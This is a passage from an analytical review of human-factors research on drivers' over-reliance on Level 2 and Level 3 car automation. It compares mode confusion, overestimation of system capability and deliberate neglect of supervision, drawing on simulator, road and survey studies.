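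The newest road evidence comes from drives in Gothenburg in September 2022, which Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson published in 2025. Sixteen people who regularly used adaptive cruise control drove a modified Volvo XC90 for about 45 minutes on a city highway. The car offered manual driving, Level 2 and an imitation of Level 3, in which a hidden person in the back seat did the driving. (Researchers call this a Wizard-of-Oz study.)

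Three of the 16 drivers accidentally switched Level 2 off, a total of six times, by pressing the brake or the accelerator. After a while they noticed on the display that it was off, but they did not understand why. "Disengaged. Something again," one of them said. A driver who does not know what switched a mode off is likely to switch it off the same way again.

These studies are small, and most of the participants were new to the car and had a researcher beside them. The studies show that attentive drivers do lose track of the active mode on real roads, but not how often owners do. Experience may not eliminate these lapses. Banks and colleagues cite a 2017 case study by Mica Endsley, who specializes in how operators keep track of their surroundings, as a sign that the lapses can persist in someone who knows both the car and the research.

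### Cars with more than one automated mode

A driver who thinks Level 2 is on when she is driving manually may take her hands off the wheel, but she still has reason to watch the road, because Level 2 requires her to. A driver who reads her messages because she thinks the car is monitoring the road has instead mistaken Level 2 for Level 3.

Feldhütter, Segler and Bengler (2018), in *Does Shifting Between Conditionally and Partially Automated Driving Lead to a Loss*, tested whether having both Level 2 and Level 3 in one car makes mode confusion worse. Drivers alternated between the two levels in one stage of the study and had only Level 2 in another. According to the summary by Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson, drivers lost track of the mode and made more mode errors when they alternated. This is better evidence about the cause than the road studies provide, because Feldhütter and colleagues varied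 the available modes and compared the errors.

The Gothenburg drives are harder to interpret as evidence of mode confusion. Five drivers took their hands off the wheel in Level 2, a total of 11 times, although the researchers had told them to keep hold of it. They may have thought they were in Level 3, but on two occasions the driver's hands hovered near the wheel, as if the driver were testing the car. Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson also suggest that some drivers had not understood the instructions, or knew the mode had changed but carried over a habit from Level 3.

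The take-over requests produced clearer cases, in which three drivers were unsure which mode the car was in after Level 3 ended. Two of them had expected it to return to Level 2, which they had used earlier, but it went to manual. All three cases followed the driver's first take-over request, so people may quickly learn that the car goes to manual when Level 3 ends. Drivers who are unsure of the mode are also in less danger than drivers who are wrong about it, because they have a reason to check.

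Few private buyers can now get a new car with both levels, so this form of confusion probably accounts for little of today's over-reliance. In *Level 2 hands-off* (2023), a study by the engineering company fka, drivers who could let go of the wheel showed no more mode confusion than drivers who had to hold it, as long as they knew their role and how the system worked beforehand. The German car industry's association commissioned the study partly to find out whether hands-free Level 2, which feels much like Level 3, causes mode confusion. The study draws on a field trial around Munich, four simulator studies and other data.

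That condition matters because many buyers never get a proper explanation. fka also counted misunderstandings of the driver's role and the system's limits as mode confusion, so the result does not separate out mistakes about which mode was active. The company did find that drivers who misread signals on the display could fail to intervene successfully.

### Who people think is driving after they step in

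Drivers can also get the mode wrong even when they miss nothing, if they misunderstand what their own actions do. Kim and colleagues surveyed 838 licensed drivers online, most of them American or British, between December 2022 and February 2023. The researchers described a car in Level 2 or Level 3, said that the driver had pressed a pedal or turned the wheel, and asked who would then mainly control the speed, the distance to the car ahead and the steering.

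The table gives the share who thought that the driver would be doing the task.

| What the driver does | Speed, Level 2 | Steering, Level 2 | Speed, Level 3 | Steering, Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presses the brake | 87.4% | 76.9% | 82.8% | 51.9% |
| Turns the wheel | 46.1% | 93.9% | 43.4% | 85.4% |
| Presses the accelerator | 86.4% | 44.4% | 82.3% | 40.8% |

Most people thought that using a pedal gave them back control of the speed and that turning the wheel gave them back control of the steering. They agreed much less about who then controlled the other function. On average, fewer than 3% chose "I don't know", so many of those who disagreed with one another were presumably fairly confident.

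Some of these errors are safer than others. About half of the respondents thought that turning the wheel in Level 2 would end the speed control, which it did in none of the nine cars. A driver who believes this will pay more attention to her speed than she needs to. The 23% who thought the car would keep steering after they braked are in more danger, because some cars stop steering. In those cars, such a driver will remember braking but still think the car is steering, so her misunderstanding of how the modes work makes her wrong about which mode is active.

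This evidence is limited because only 229 of the respondents had used both adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping assistance, and nobody was driving at the time. More than 99% also said they would keep their hands on the wheel after stepping in at Level 2, which would prevent the worst outcome if they did so. The figures were lower for Level 3, where 34% said they would not hold the wheel after braking.

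The word "mainly" may also have affected the answers. Nearly everyone here thought the driver steers after turning the wheel, whereas most owners in the survey by Mueller and colleagues thought their car kept helping. Both can be true if the system assists while the driver does most of the steering.

Many owners are unsure even which systems their cars have. *Do I have it?* (Mohammad, Kim and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,487 American owners in the summer of 2025. All had cars from model year 2021 or later that came standard with adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping assistance, according to a Consumer Reports catalogue. Even so, 17.1% said their car had no adaptive cruise control and 29.4% said it had no lane-keeping assistance. Owners of newer cars did better. The estimated share who would answer correctly about lane keeping rose from about 61% for 2021 models to over 90% for 2025 models.

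Mohammad and colleagues treat this knowledge as the first layer of mode awareness, which is reasonable because drivers cannot keep track of a mode they have never heard of. But the figures show weak knowledge of the car, not over-reliance. A driver who thinks her car cannot keep its lane has no reason to let it steer. Those who were both wrong and unsure often explained that they had never tried the system.

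Believing that a car has a system it lacks would be the dangerous mistake. Mohammad and colleagues could not detect this mistake because every car in their sample was supposed to have both systems.

### Owners who say they always know

The main evidence against widespread mode confusion is what owners report. *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars* (Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues, 2021) surveyed users of Level 2 cars between November 2020 and January 2021, asking how far they agreed with the statement "I always know when my car is in partly automated driving mode." The 645 who answered gave it an average of 4.42 out of 5. About 59% agreed strongly, another 30% agreed, and about 5% disagreed.

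Unlike most people in the road studies, these owners had used their cars in daily life and may have got past the beginner's trouble with the controls. But they weren't typical drivers. Nordhoff and colleagues recruited through Tesla owners' clubs and charging stations, online car forums and Toyota's European staff. People who join a club for their car probably know its displays better than most. About 80% of the wider sample were men, and Toyota helped to fund the work.

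A more serious objection is that a questionnaire can pick up only the confusion that drivers later discover, because a confused driver does not know that she is confused. The Warwickshire driver who "had a handle on it" would presumably have sincerely agreed with the statement if asked straight afterwards.

This reply is sound, but if every confident answer may hide an undetected error, no survey could count against the theory. Drivers should discover at least some of their mistakes, because a car that nobody is steering soon drifts, and a car that is not holding its distance gets too close to the one in front. Owners who were often surprised in this way would be unlikely to say that they always know which mode is active.

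The answers from Nordhoff and colleagues' respondents therefore make frequent, noticeable confusion unlikely among experienced enthusiasts, but they do not rule out brief or occasional lapses. Someone who uses Level 2 every day and once a month loses track of whether it is on could still tick "strongly agree", and one such lapse at a bend can cause a crash.

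## The case that drivers know the rules and neglect supervision anyway

A driver who knows which mode her car is in and where the system fails may still stop watching the road because she is bored or wants to use her phone. Researchers therefore can't conclude that an inattentive driver overestimated the system just because she knew the mode, or that she lost track of the mode just because she could list the system's limits. They also have to look for drivers who made neither mistake.

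### Drivers who knew what Level 2 required

*Mode Errors and Intentional Violations in Visual Monitoring* (Boos, Feldhütter and colleagues, 2020) tries to distinguish drivers who mistake the mode from drivers who know it needs constant supervision and deliberately don't supervise, which it calls an intentional violation. Thirty people drove for 60 minutes in a simulator while eye trackers recorded where they looked. Their monitoring fell substantially during Level 2, and it fell further the longer the system ran without a fault. In structured interviews afterwards, more than half said they had neglected monitoring even though they knew the car was in Level 2 and that they had to monitor it.

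The rest were not necessarily confused, since some may have kept watching. *How to Keep Drivers Attentive during Level 2 Automation?* (Hecht, Zhou and Bengler, 2022) lists the study among those on cars with both Level 2 and Level 3, so the drivers could have mixed up the modes. It also reports that Boos and colleagues found drivers neglected supervision because of over-reliance, physical tiredness and the greater appeal of other activities. "Over-reliance" here seems to mean that drivers trusted the system to cope.

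Those reasons make it less clear that participants knowingly chose to neglect supervision. A tired driver may not have decided anything, and one who trusted the system to cope may have overestimated it. The interviews show only that most participants correctly understood the mode and their duty.

Hecht and colleagues reused the interview in their own simulator study of 32 people, most of them students. The participants drove through a city for 20 minutes in Level 2 and ten in Level 4, in which nobody has to supervise and the car stops itself if the driver fails to take over. After a short stretch of manual driving, they drove another ten minutes in Level 2. They had their phones and a tablet with games and videos, but were told that they could use them only in Level 4 and that Level 2 could malfunction at any time.

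Half the participants had an ordinary display. They looked at the road 84% of the time in the first ten minutes, 67% in the next ten and 62% in the final stretch of Level 2. The number using a phone or tablet rose from two of the 16 to seven and then eight. The other half also saw a short message encouraging them to keep supervising, with an emoticon, every three minutes. They kept looking at the road about 85% of the time, and by the final stretch none of them used a phone or tablet.

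Afterwards, 29 of the 32 drivers correctly answered all three questions about their duties in Level 2. The researchers judged only one driver to be confused about the mode. He had noticed no difference in how the car drove in Level 2 and Level 4, so he decided he could do other things. That seems at least as much a judgement about the car's ability as a mistake about which mode was on.

### Choosing to look away

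Some drivers openly describe choosing to neglect supervision. For *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues (2023) interviewed 103 Tesla users between February and June 2022. All had Autopilot, which Tesla intended mainly for motorways, and 82% also had the beta version of Full Self-Driving, which worked on city streets. Forty-six described failing to monitor Autopilot or taking their eyes off the road while using it.

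One driver looked away for a couple of minutes at a time on straight roads with a long view ahead. "I know you shouldn't do that," the driver said, but added that almost three years' experience with Autopilot made it a controlled environment. Another looked away for 15 to 20 seconds to answer emails on familiar roads. That driver had done much the same before owning a Tesla, and used to read an entire newspaper on a phone in a Honda Civic, so automation didn't create the habit, though it may have made it easier.

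Some interviewees deliberately found ways to avoid the car's reminders, which Nordhoff and colleagues regard as a knowing violation. These drivers presumably knew that the car required their attention. But the researchers attribute other behaviour to misunderstanding or inexperience, such as using Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, which 48 people mentioned. One had not realised at first that it was meant for highways.

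The most useful evidence is that drivers relaxed with Autopilot but watched the beta closely because it made so many mistakes, even though both were Level 2 systems with the same duty to supervise. The driver with three years' experience estimated their attention at about 80% of normal with Autopilot and 200% with the beta. Drivers who adjust their supervision this way are responding to the risk they expect rather than to the rule.

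The comparison is imperfect because city streets demand more attention than motorways. Tesla had also emailed beta users to warn them against complacency (Nordhoff and De Winter, 2023, *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*). The interviewees, 91% of them men, came from online Tesla communities, so the counts show what enthusiasts mentioned and can't be read as rates among owners.

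The software has changed a great deal since 2022, and TechSpot reports that some owners now use Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips. If frequent mistakes kept the beta's users alert, a version that makes fewer will give drivers less reason to watch.

### When the estimate of risk is wrong

A driver who decides that a message is worth looking away from the road for five seconds has estimated the risk, perhaps badly. If she thinks the car will brake for anything that appears in that time, she overestimates the system. If she knows it could miss a stopped lorry but thinks she is unlikely to meet one, she understands the system's limits but may misjudge how likely that is. Only the second driver clearly knows that she needs to supervise the car and neglects to do so.

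Experience is a poor guide to the risk of looking away. Suppose one in 10,000 long glances away from the road coincides with a fault the driver has to correct. She could look away 1,000 times and still have about a 90% chance of never encountering one. She would then feel she had tested the system thoroughly.

After only ten minutes, some participants in Hecht and colleagues' study picked up a phone in Level 2. They explained that a failure seemed unlikely because the drive had been flawless so far and the car was about to offer Level 4. They knew the rule but broke it because they trusted the system, so their behavior fits both knowing neglect and overestimated capability.

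The same is true of a Tesla driver who told Nordhoff and colleagues that Autopilot "does come in handy" after a few too many drinks. The driver knew they were impaired and was counting on the car to make up for it. This was a violation, but the driver's mistaken belief that the car could compensate made it seem reasonable.

### Attention that drifts without a decision

Drivers can also stop supervising without choosing to. People find it hard to keep watching something that almost never goes wrong, and their attention fades the longer they try, which psychologists call a decline in vigilance. Hecht and colleagues cite aviation research in which people monitoring highly reliable automation trusted it more and monitored it less well over time.

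One of the Tesla users was listening to music on a long highway drive when the car signalled and began to move towards an exit. The driver thought this was a malfunction and switched the system off, then looked at the map and saw it was the right exit. Fifteen of the 103 interviewees said their minds had wandered or they had nodded off with Autopilot on.

Such a driver may look attentive. *When Context Dominates* (2026), a study of how drivers take over from a semi-automated car, found that a side task had little effect on their control of the car, although it affected their reported workload, physiological responses and brain activity. The study suggests that drivers without a side task may not be a neutral baseline, because passive monitoring may be a distinct state. This is only an interpretation, but it should make researchers wary of assuming that a driver with nothing else to do is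 fully ready to take over.

Hecht and colleagues found something similar at the end of the drive in their study. On a long bend, the car began to follow a line of tar instead of the lane markings, without warning. The drivers who had seen the messages were less distracted beforehand, yet 14 of the 16 in each group hit a parked car. The researchers suggest that the fault was hard to recognise in the roughly seven seconds available, and two participants said their minds had wandered.

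Drifting attention can also lead a driver to choose a distraction. *Buzz Buzz* (2026), a paper on warning drivers through vibration, cites a 2018 review by Cunningham and Regan which found that people take up other tasks partly because supervising is passive, monotonous and boring. A driver who notices her attention slipping from the strain of watching may choose to pick up her phone to stay alert.

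Falling asleep is the extreme form of neglecting supervision. Fadilpasic (2026), in *'Full Self-Driving' Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel*, reports dozens of cases in the United States and Canada. We can't tell from this count whether the system makes sleep more likely, because drivers also fall asleep in ordinary cars. It is also not always clear what the driver chose. People don't choose to fall asleep, but some choose to set out tired, and some of those may do so because they expect the car to cope.

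Other drivers may be willing to supervise but unable to do it well. Osmonbekov raises this concern about Tesla promoting the system to older people, because those who need it most may be the least able to supervise it.

### What drivers learn from attention reminders

Most Level 2 cars remind drivers who seem to have stopped supervising, and field studies have found that drivers learn from these reminders. If drivers' attention simply drifted, one might expect each reminder to bring it back but their behavior to change little from week to week.

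In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) analysed a month of driving by 14 people who had never used partial automation. Each borrowed a 2020 Tesla Model 3 with software from 2021 or 2022. Autopilot's first reminder was visual. If the driver did not respond, the car added sounds, and eventually it slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

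Between the first week and the fourth, first-stage reminders per 1,000 miles driven with Autopilot rose by 26%, while reminders that escalated beyond the first stage fell by 64%. Around the first-stage reminders, the share of time drivers spent looking off the road and the share they spent doing things unrelated to driving each rose by nine percentage points. Drivers also took their hands off the wheel again sooner after a reminder ended. Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers had learned when they could do other things without triggering the more unpleasant stages.

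A driver who responds promptly to a reminder and then goes back to her phone understands what the car requires and appears to be choosing to do the minimum. But she may also have misunderstood her duty. David Harkey says in IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) that people trained to think that satisfying the reminder counts as paying attention will do exactly that. Such a driver would know which mode was on and might not overestimate the car, yet sincerely believe that she was supervising it properly.

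The reminders are also only a rough measure of neglect. Where the video showed the driver's hands, about half of the first-stage reminders began with at least one hand already on the wheel. One person accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. That driver's behaviour may not be typical, though it shows how persistent some drivers can be.

In *Rinse and repeat* (2024), Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues compared assisted and manual driving. Between 2016 and 2019, they lent 2017 Volvo S90s to 29 people around Boston for four weeks each. The drivers fell into three groups because Volvo updated the software twice during the study. The table shows the share of motorway driving time drivers spent on activities that needed their eyes and hands, such as using a phone or eating.

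| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Level 2, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Level 2, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

Groups A and B started out more careful with Level 2 than without it and ended up less careful. That is hard to explain by ignorance of the duty to supervise, unless the drivers forgot it within a month. Growing trust could explain the change just as well as boredom could.

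The figures for the last two weeks are uncertain, however, because they come from only about an hour of Level 2 driving in group A and just over half an hour in group B. The overall increase was statistically significant only in group B. Group C provides much more data, but its drivers were distracted from the start. They also had newer software with more insistent reminders, drove more, and had received training that emphasised the system's benefits, so it is impossible to tell which of these differences mattered.

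### Cameras, and what drivers now hear about phones

Both field studies used cars that monitored attention through the steering wheel, whereas many newer systems use cameras. Even so, Alexandra Mueller, who led development of IIHS's ratings of partial automation safeguards, says in the institute's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* that many vehicles do not adequately monitor whether the driver is watching the road or ready to take control.

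In the Munich experiment by Nkusi and colleagues, gaze warnings may have stopped distraction from growing as it did in Volvo groups A and B, but the experiment can't confirm this because every driver received them. A camera also can't detect when a driver who is looking at the road is thinking about something else.

Reuters' *Misuse of driver-assistance systems biggest risk to road safety, survey finds* (July 2026) reported that transport specialists ranked drivers' misuse of assistance systems and distraction by in-car features as greater risks than mechanical problems. The article quotes a call to make sure that the systems "are really explained" to users, but an explanation would do little for the Tesla driver who already knew that "you shouldn't do that".

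Drivers also hear conflicting accounts of the rule. In December 2025, someone asked Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, whether drivers could text while using the latest Full Self-Driving software. He replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes," but safety experts called this illegal (Fortune, 2025). Nearly every US state bans texting at the wheel, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla Full Self-Driving, Now With More Texting And Driving*. In July 2026, Tesla still required the driver to be attentive and ready to take over "at any time," according to its web page *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Helps a Customer Maintain Independence*.

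Drivers knowingly neglect supervision only if they know the rule. A driver who texts in light traffic because Musk said she could may know that the car is in Level 2, and even know what it tends to miss, but believe that Tesla permits texting. Another driver may have read the fine print and be using what Musk said as an excuse.

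## Whether overestimation and mode confusion are separate explanations

A driver who texts because she believes Tesla permits it knows which mode her car is in but is wrong about her own duty. Some researchers would call this mode confusion and others would not. Under the wider definitions of mode confusion, overestimation is one kind of it, so the two can't be competing explanations.

### Where researchers draw the line

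*Classifying Older Drivers' Gaze Behaviour during Automated versus Non-Automated Driving* (Haghzare, Campos and Mihailidis, 2024) gives the narrowest definition of mode confusion. As Plum and Shi report it, mode confusion arises when a driver knows what every mode does but is wrong about which one is on. Under this definition, mistakenly thinking that Level 2 will brake for any obstacle isn't mode confusion.

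*Perception's Role for Mental Model Formation in Automated Driving* (Novakazi, 2025) also defines mode confusion as being unaware of which mode is on, whether or not the driver otherwise understands the modes.

Van der Ploeg and colleagues start from a much broader idea, a mismatch between the user's mental model and reality, and give three causes for it:

- The driver misperceives what the system is doing. Her car slows on a hill, for example, and she thinks the adaptive cruise control has reacted to traffic. Or a signal on the display persuades her that the car has detected a pedestrian it has missed.
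- The driver has wrong or incomplete knowledge of how the system works. She may believe that emergency braking responds to every kind of obstacle when it responds only to vehicles.
- The driver misjudges what the system's behaviour means for safety. She takes her eyes off the road without realising that the car can't handle a complicated merge.

Of these examples, only the one on the hill has to involve a mistake about the mode, and only if the cruise control is off. The emergency-braking example is plain overestimation. The broad definition suits the work's purpose of helping an approval authority find ways a car's displays and controls can mislead a driver. But when van der Ploeg and colleagues trace an imaginary crash step by step, they choose a case that fits a narrower definition. A driver on a motorway presses the button next to the one for hands-free Level 2, gets no feedback, believes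 the system is on and lets go of the wheel. The car drifts into the next lane and hits another vehicle.

Kim and colleagues, in their paper on the Gothenburg drives, go further still and group several distinct problems under mode confusion. They include drivers who have the mode wrong, drivers who have it right but misunderstand what the car will do, and drivers who understand both but don't behave accordingly, perhaps out of habit. They also include uncertainty about the driver's role. Read literally, their definition covers even drivers who knowingly neglect what they should be doing.

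Mohammad and colleagues use "mode confusion" in their abstract for drivers who misjudge what their car's systems can do, but in the introduction to the same paper they use it for drivers who misjudge which mode is active or overlook a mode altogether.

| Source | What counts as mode confusion | Does overestimation alone count? |
|---|---|---|
| Haghzare and colleagues | Knowing what the modes do but not which is active | No |
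| Novakazi | Not being aware of which mode is active | No |
| Van der Ploeg and colleagues | Any mismatch between mental model and reality | Yes |
| Kim and colleagues | Errors about the mode, its behaviour or the driver's role | Yes |
| Mohammad and colleagues, abstract | Misjudging what the systems can do | Yes |
| Mohammad and colleagues, introduction | Misjudging the active mode or overlooking one | No |

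### Two accounts of the same 16 drives

Soyeon Kim, Fjollë Novakazi and MariAnne Karlsson explained the same drivers' errors differently in two 2025 papers. Both papers are about drives in Gothenburg in which 16 people used Level 2 automation and an imitation of Level 3.

Kim and colleagues sort the errors by what happened. "Transition challenges" are the times when drivers switched Level 2 off by accident or tried to switch Level 3 on where it wasn't available. "Mode confusion" covers hands off the wheel in Level 2, hands on the wheel in Level 3, and uncertainty about the mode after a take-over request. Kim and colleagues mainly blame the car's design, which requires people to operate several modes they can't easily tell apart.

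Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson (2025), in *Mind Over Matter*, looked for the belief behind each error. They first classified what the driver did. An error of omission was a failure to do something the car had asked for. An error of commission was an action that was wrong, out of place or unnecessary. Mode confusion was anything the driver did or said that suggested the driver was wrong about the automation's state. They excluded deliberate experiments, such as accelerating to see whether the car would let the driver override it.

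They then assigned each error to one of four sources, using a scheme Novakazi had developed from four earlier studies. "Purpose of the system" means the driver's idea of how much of the driving the system is supposed to do. "Anticipation" covers expectations picked up from the media or friends, and "experience of usage" covers habits and comparisons from other cars. "Situational trust" is the driver's view of which roads and traffic the system can handle. For each error on the video, the researchers checked what the driver said at the time and in the interview afterwards, and named a source only when the evidence agreed.

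| Error | Purpose of the system | Anticipation | Experience of usage | Situational trust | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Commission | 2 | 12 | 12 | 11 | 37 |
| Mode confusion | 24 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 25 |
| All errors | 28 | 12 | 13 | 11 | 64 |

In 24 of 25 cases, the driver had apparently not understood what the two systems were for, so mode confusion looks like a symptom of that misunderstanding. Novakazi and colleagues conclude that drivers' beliefs before they set off matter more than the display.

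The sources of error probably overlapped more than the table shows. The researchers say that the four sources are intertwined in a driver's mind, but they assigned each error only its dominant source so that they could count them. If a driver lets go of the wheel in Level 2 partly because she has read that cars can now steer themselves and partly because she hasn't grasped how Level 2 differs from Level 3, only one of those reasons appears in the table.

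The categories also overlap. Novakazi and colleagues counted drivers as mode-confused if they were unsure which mode was active or mixed up what the two modes do. Drivers who mix up what the modes do have, almost by definition, misunderstood what the modes are for. The link between mode confusion and "purpose of the system" therefore comes partly from the coding, so a figure close to 25 out of 25 is less surprising than it seems.

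Two papers interpret the same driver's remark differently. While using Level 3 with both hands on the wheel, the driver said, "I'm trying to figure out the difference between the two different systems." Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that the display had not made the driver sufficiently aware of the current mode. Novakazi and colleagues take it as a sign that the driver knew there were two modes but not how they differed. The second reading seems closer to the driver's words, but the same three people wrote both papers and evidently found both readings reasonable.

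They also interpret the display results differently. Each participant used two displays, a sparse one that had caused misunderstandings in an earlier study and a new one meant to be clearer. Novakazi and colleagues counted ten mode confusions with the old display and 15 with the new one, which supports their view that a better display can't solve the problem alone. Kim and colleagues found that drivers took their hands off the wheel in Level 2 seven times with the new display and four times with the old one. They suggest this was because the old display had a large central picture of a hand on the wheel, while the new one had only a small icon. If so, the new display was worse in at least one respect, and its failure to reduce errors is weaker evidence for the power of preconceptions.

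### What the counts can support

A few drivers made most of the errors. According to the table in *Mind Over Matter*, five people made all 37 errors of commission, an average of more than seven each, and eight people accounted for the 25 mode confusions. A driver who acts on one misunderstanding six times adds six errors with the same source, so the 64 errors amount to far fewer than 64 independent pieces of evidence.

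Even the number of drivers who made errors of commission is uncertain. The table lists five, but the text quotes eight people to illustrate the beliefs behind these errors. Some of the eight may have expressed a belief without acting on it, though this isn't clear from the paper.

The paper led by Kim has a similar problem. According to its text, four drivers tried to switch on Level 3 outside its operating conditions, but its table lists 15 drivers and 19 attempts. Four is more likely to be right, because the text describes drivers trying repeatedly, which fits 19 attempts by four people better than 19 by 15. *Mind Over Matter* also classes such attempts as errors of commission, and its table lists only five people who made those errors.

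Kim and colleagues classify 26 observations as mode confusion, 11 with the old display and 15 with the new one. Novakazi and colleagues have 25, 10 with the old display and 15 with the new one. Neither paper matches its cases to the other's, but the totals are so close that the two papers probably describe almost the same events.

If they do, nearly half of the mode confusions in both papers are the reverse of over-reliance. In 12 of the 26 observations Kim and colleagues list, drivers kept their hands on the wheel in Level 3, where they were free to let go. Three people account for all 12, and two of them held on throughout every stretch of Level 3. They may not have seen how the levels differed, or may not have trusted the car. Some participants also thought the law left them no choice. "I consider myself responsible 100% of the time," one told the researchers. Whatever the reason, this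 behaviour can't help explain over-reliance.

The other 14 observations include the three in which drivers were unsure of the mode after a take-over request and the two hands-off cases in which the driver seemed to be testing the car. That leaves nine observations of over-reliance that mode confusion might explain, though overestimation might explain them equally well.

The attempts to switch on Level 3 are better evidence on whether the two errors can occur separately. A driver who presses the buttons to start Level 3 presumably knows that it isn't on yet. If she also thinks it will work on any road, she overestimates the system without being wrong about the mode. At least two participants seem to have thought something like this. One said, "You can use it anywhere, everywhere," although the researchers had explained before the drive where Level 3 would be available. Another had read about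 such systems and thought they worked well in the city.

Kim and colleagues suggest a more mundane explanation for these attempts, that drivers were learning by trial and error how to switch the system on. The attempts also did no harm, because the car didn't respond and the driver kept driving.

### A driver who thinks Level 2 works like Level 3

Some cases are hard to classify under any definition. Suppose a driver has pressed the button for Level 2, has seen the right icon appear and could tell a passenger what the system is called. But she thinks it monitors the road and will alert her when she needs to take over, so she behaves as she would if she thought Level 3 were on.

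Whether the driver is wrong about the mode depends on what a mode is. If it is a state of the car that a button selects and an icon identifies, she knows the mode but overestimates what it can do. If it is a division of labour between car and driver, she is also wrong about the mode, because she misunderstands that division. Researchers can easily adopt the second definition without noticing, because the SAE levels are defined by who does what. A driver who has never heard of the levels is more likely to think of modes in terms of buttons and names.

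One way to decide is to imagine telling her, "You're in Level 2," using whatever name the carmaker gives it. If she looks up in alarm, she had lost track of the mode. If she says "I know" and goes back to her phone, she had not, and the problem is what she thinks Level 2 does. (She may also know perfectly well what it does and not care, which would be knowing neglect.)

The test fails for a driver who has never distinguished the two modes. The Gothenburg driver who was trying to work out the difference between the systems may have been in this position. Someone who thinks of both modes as "the car driving" can't mistake one for the other, so asking which she thought was active won't get a useful answer. She lacks general mode knowledge. She will overestimate Level 2 if she treats both modes as Level 3, and will hold the wheel unnecessarily if she treats both as Level 2.

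Plum and Shi allow for such cases by placing mode awareness and mode confusion on a spectrum, since a driver's general knowledge and knowledge of the current mode can both be partly right. This is a sensible way to describe drivers, but it makes them harder to count.

Most owners' errors are easier to classify because their cars have no Level 3. An owner who knows that Level 2 is on and thinks it will monitor the road is overestimating it rather than confusing modes.

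### How each error can lead to the other

Drivers may work out what mode they are in, or at least what they have to do, from how well the car drives. For *Who's in charge?* (2020), Novakazi, Johansson and colleagues interviewed 20 people who had driven around the San Francisco Bay Area for about 90 minutes in rush-hour traffic in June 2019. The Volvo they drove offered Level 2 and, in dense traffic, a simulated Level 4 in which a hidden driver controlled the car. In Level 4 the steering wheel locked, the central screen offered apps such as YouTube, and participants had up to a minute to take back control when prompted.

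Before the drive, the researchers explained what each mode did and who was responsible in it. Afterwards, only two of the 20 participants had it right for both modes. The researchers conclude that the more control the car seemed to have, the less responsible drivers felt. In Level 2, some found the steering so good that they thought they didn't need to intervene. Some felt they were competing with the car for control, and took this to mean that it wanted to take over and that they could disengage.

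A driver who reasons this way correctly observes that the car is steering well, but concludes that she has a role that belongs to a higher level of automation. If the car has a higher mode, she could then easily assume it is active. The man in Hecht and colleagues' simulator who noticed no difference between Level 2 and Level 4, and so turned to other things, may have made that assumption.

*Who's in charge?* makes it plausible that smooth driving leads drivers to mistake the mode, but offers little evidence that it does. A table in the paper lists the reasons participants gave for feeling more or less responsible. In Level 2, one person mentioned that the car was steering, accelerating and braking, and one mentioned that it performed very well without the driver's help. Nine people said they felt responsible because they were still monitoring and steering. Most participants felt responsible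 in both modes, so the most common mistake was feeling responsible in Level 4, when the car was responsible. The interviews don't establish that anyone in Level 2 thought Level 4 was on.

False beliefs about the system can also stop a driver from noticing that the mode has changed. Van der Ploeg and colleagues note that someone who misunderstands how a system works may misread its signals. In the IIHS survey, many owners thought the car always keeps steering after the driver nudges the wheel. An owner who believes this may see the steering icon turn grey and think the assistance has only paused briefly while she steers.

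Mode confusion could also lead to overestimation. Suppose a driver whose car has both Level 2 and Level 3 automation believes Level 2 is on when Level 3 is actually on. She watches the car handle ten minutes of traffic and attributes its performance to Level 2. The next day, on a road where only Level 2 is available, she expects the car to perform just as well.

It could happen in a simpler car too. A driver brakes, which switches off the automated steering, but she doesn't notice and keeps her hands resting on the wheel. She steers round the next gentle bend without thinking and believes the car did it. This is conjecture, and a driver who discovers her mistake might well trust the car less afterwards. Kim and colleagues suggest that, even without a mistake about the mode, a good experience of Level 3 may raise a driver's trust in the car as a whole and make her more relaxed in Level 2.

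### One category or two

The argument for treating overestimation and mode confusion as one category is that safety depends on the gap between what the driver expects the car to do and what it does. A driver who expects the car to brake for a stopped lorry will react late if it doesn't, whether she has overestimated the car's abilities or mistaken which mode it is in.

*Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023), which deals largely with aviation, describes a precise definition of mode confusion from research that uses mathematics to check the safety of machines and their operators. The definition compares the machine's safety-relevant behaviour, as the operator senses it, with the behaviour in the operator's mental model. Roughly, mode confusion exists when the machine can act, or fail to act, in a way that the mental model rules out. The definition does not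 distinguish a wrong belief about which mode is active from a wrong belief about what that mode does.

*Who's in charge?* argues that the term "mode awareness" should include an understanding of what each mode can do, because knowing that Level 2 is on is of little use to a driver who doesn't know what Level 2 leaves to her. A carmaker that tested only whether drivers could name the active mode would miss people who name it correctly but still read a newspaper while driving.

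These are good reasons to study the two errors together, but the errors are still distinct. A driver's expectations of her car depend on which mode she thinks is on and what she thinks that mode does. She can be wrong about either one alone, or about both in ways that cancel out.

A driver might think Level 3 is on when the car is in Level 2, but also believe, like some of the Gothenburg participants, that she has to watch the road in Level 3. She would then supervise the car properly. Teaching her that Level 3 lets her look away would put her in danger if she still had the mode wrong. A researcher who recorded only whether her expectations matched the car's behaviour would have seen nothing wrong before the lesson and would not have predicted the danger.

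Mode confusion can also make a driver rely on the car too little, whereas overestimation can only make her rely on it too much. Mode confusion usually begins when the mode changes, or when the driver tries to change it and fails, and she can correct it by reading the display. But a belief that the car brakes for everything lasts from one trip to the next, and a mode icon won't correct it.

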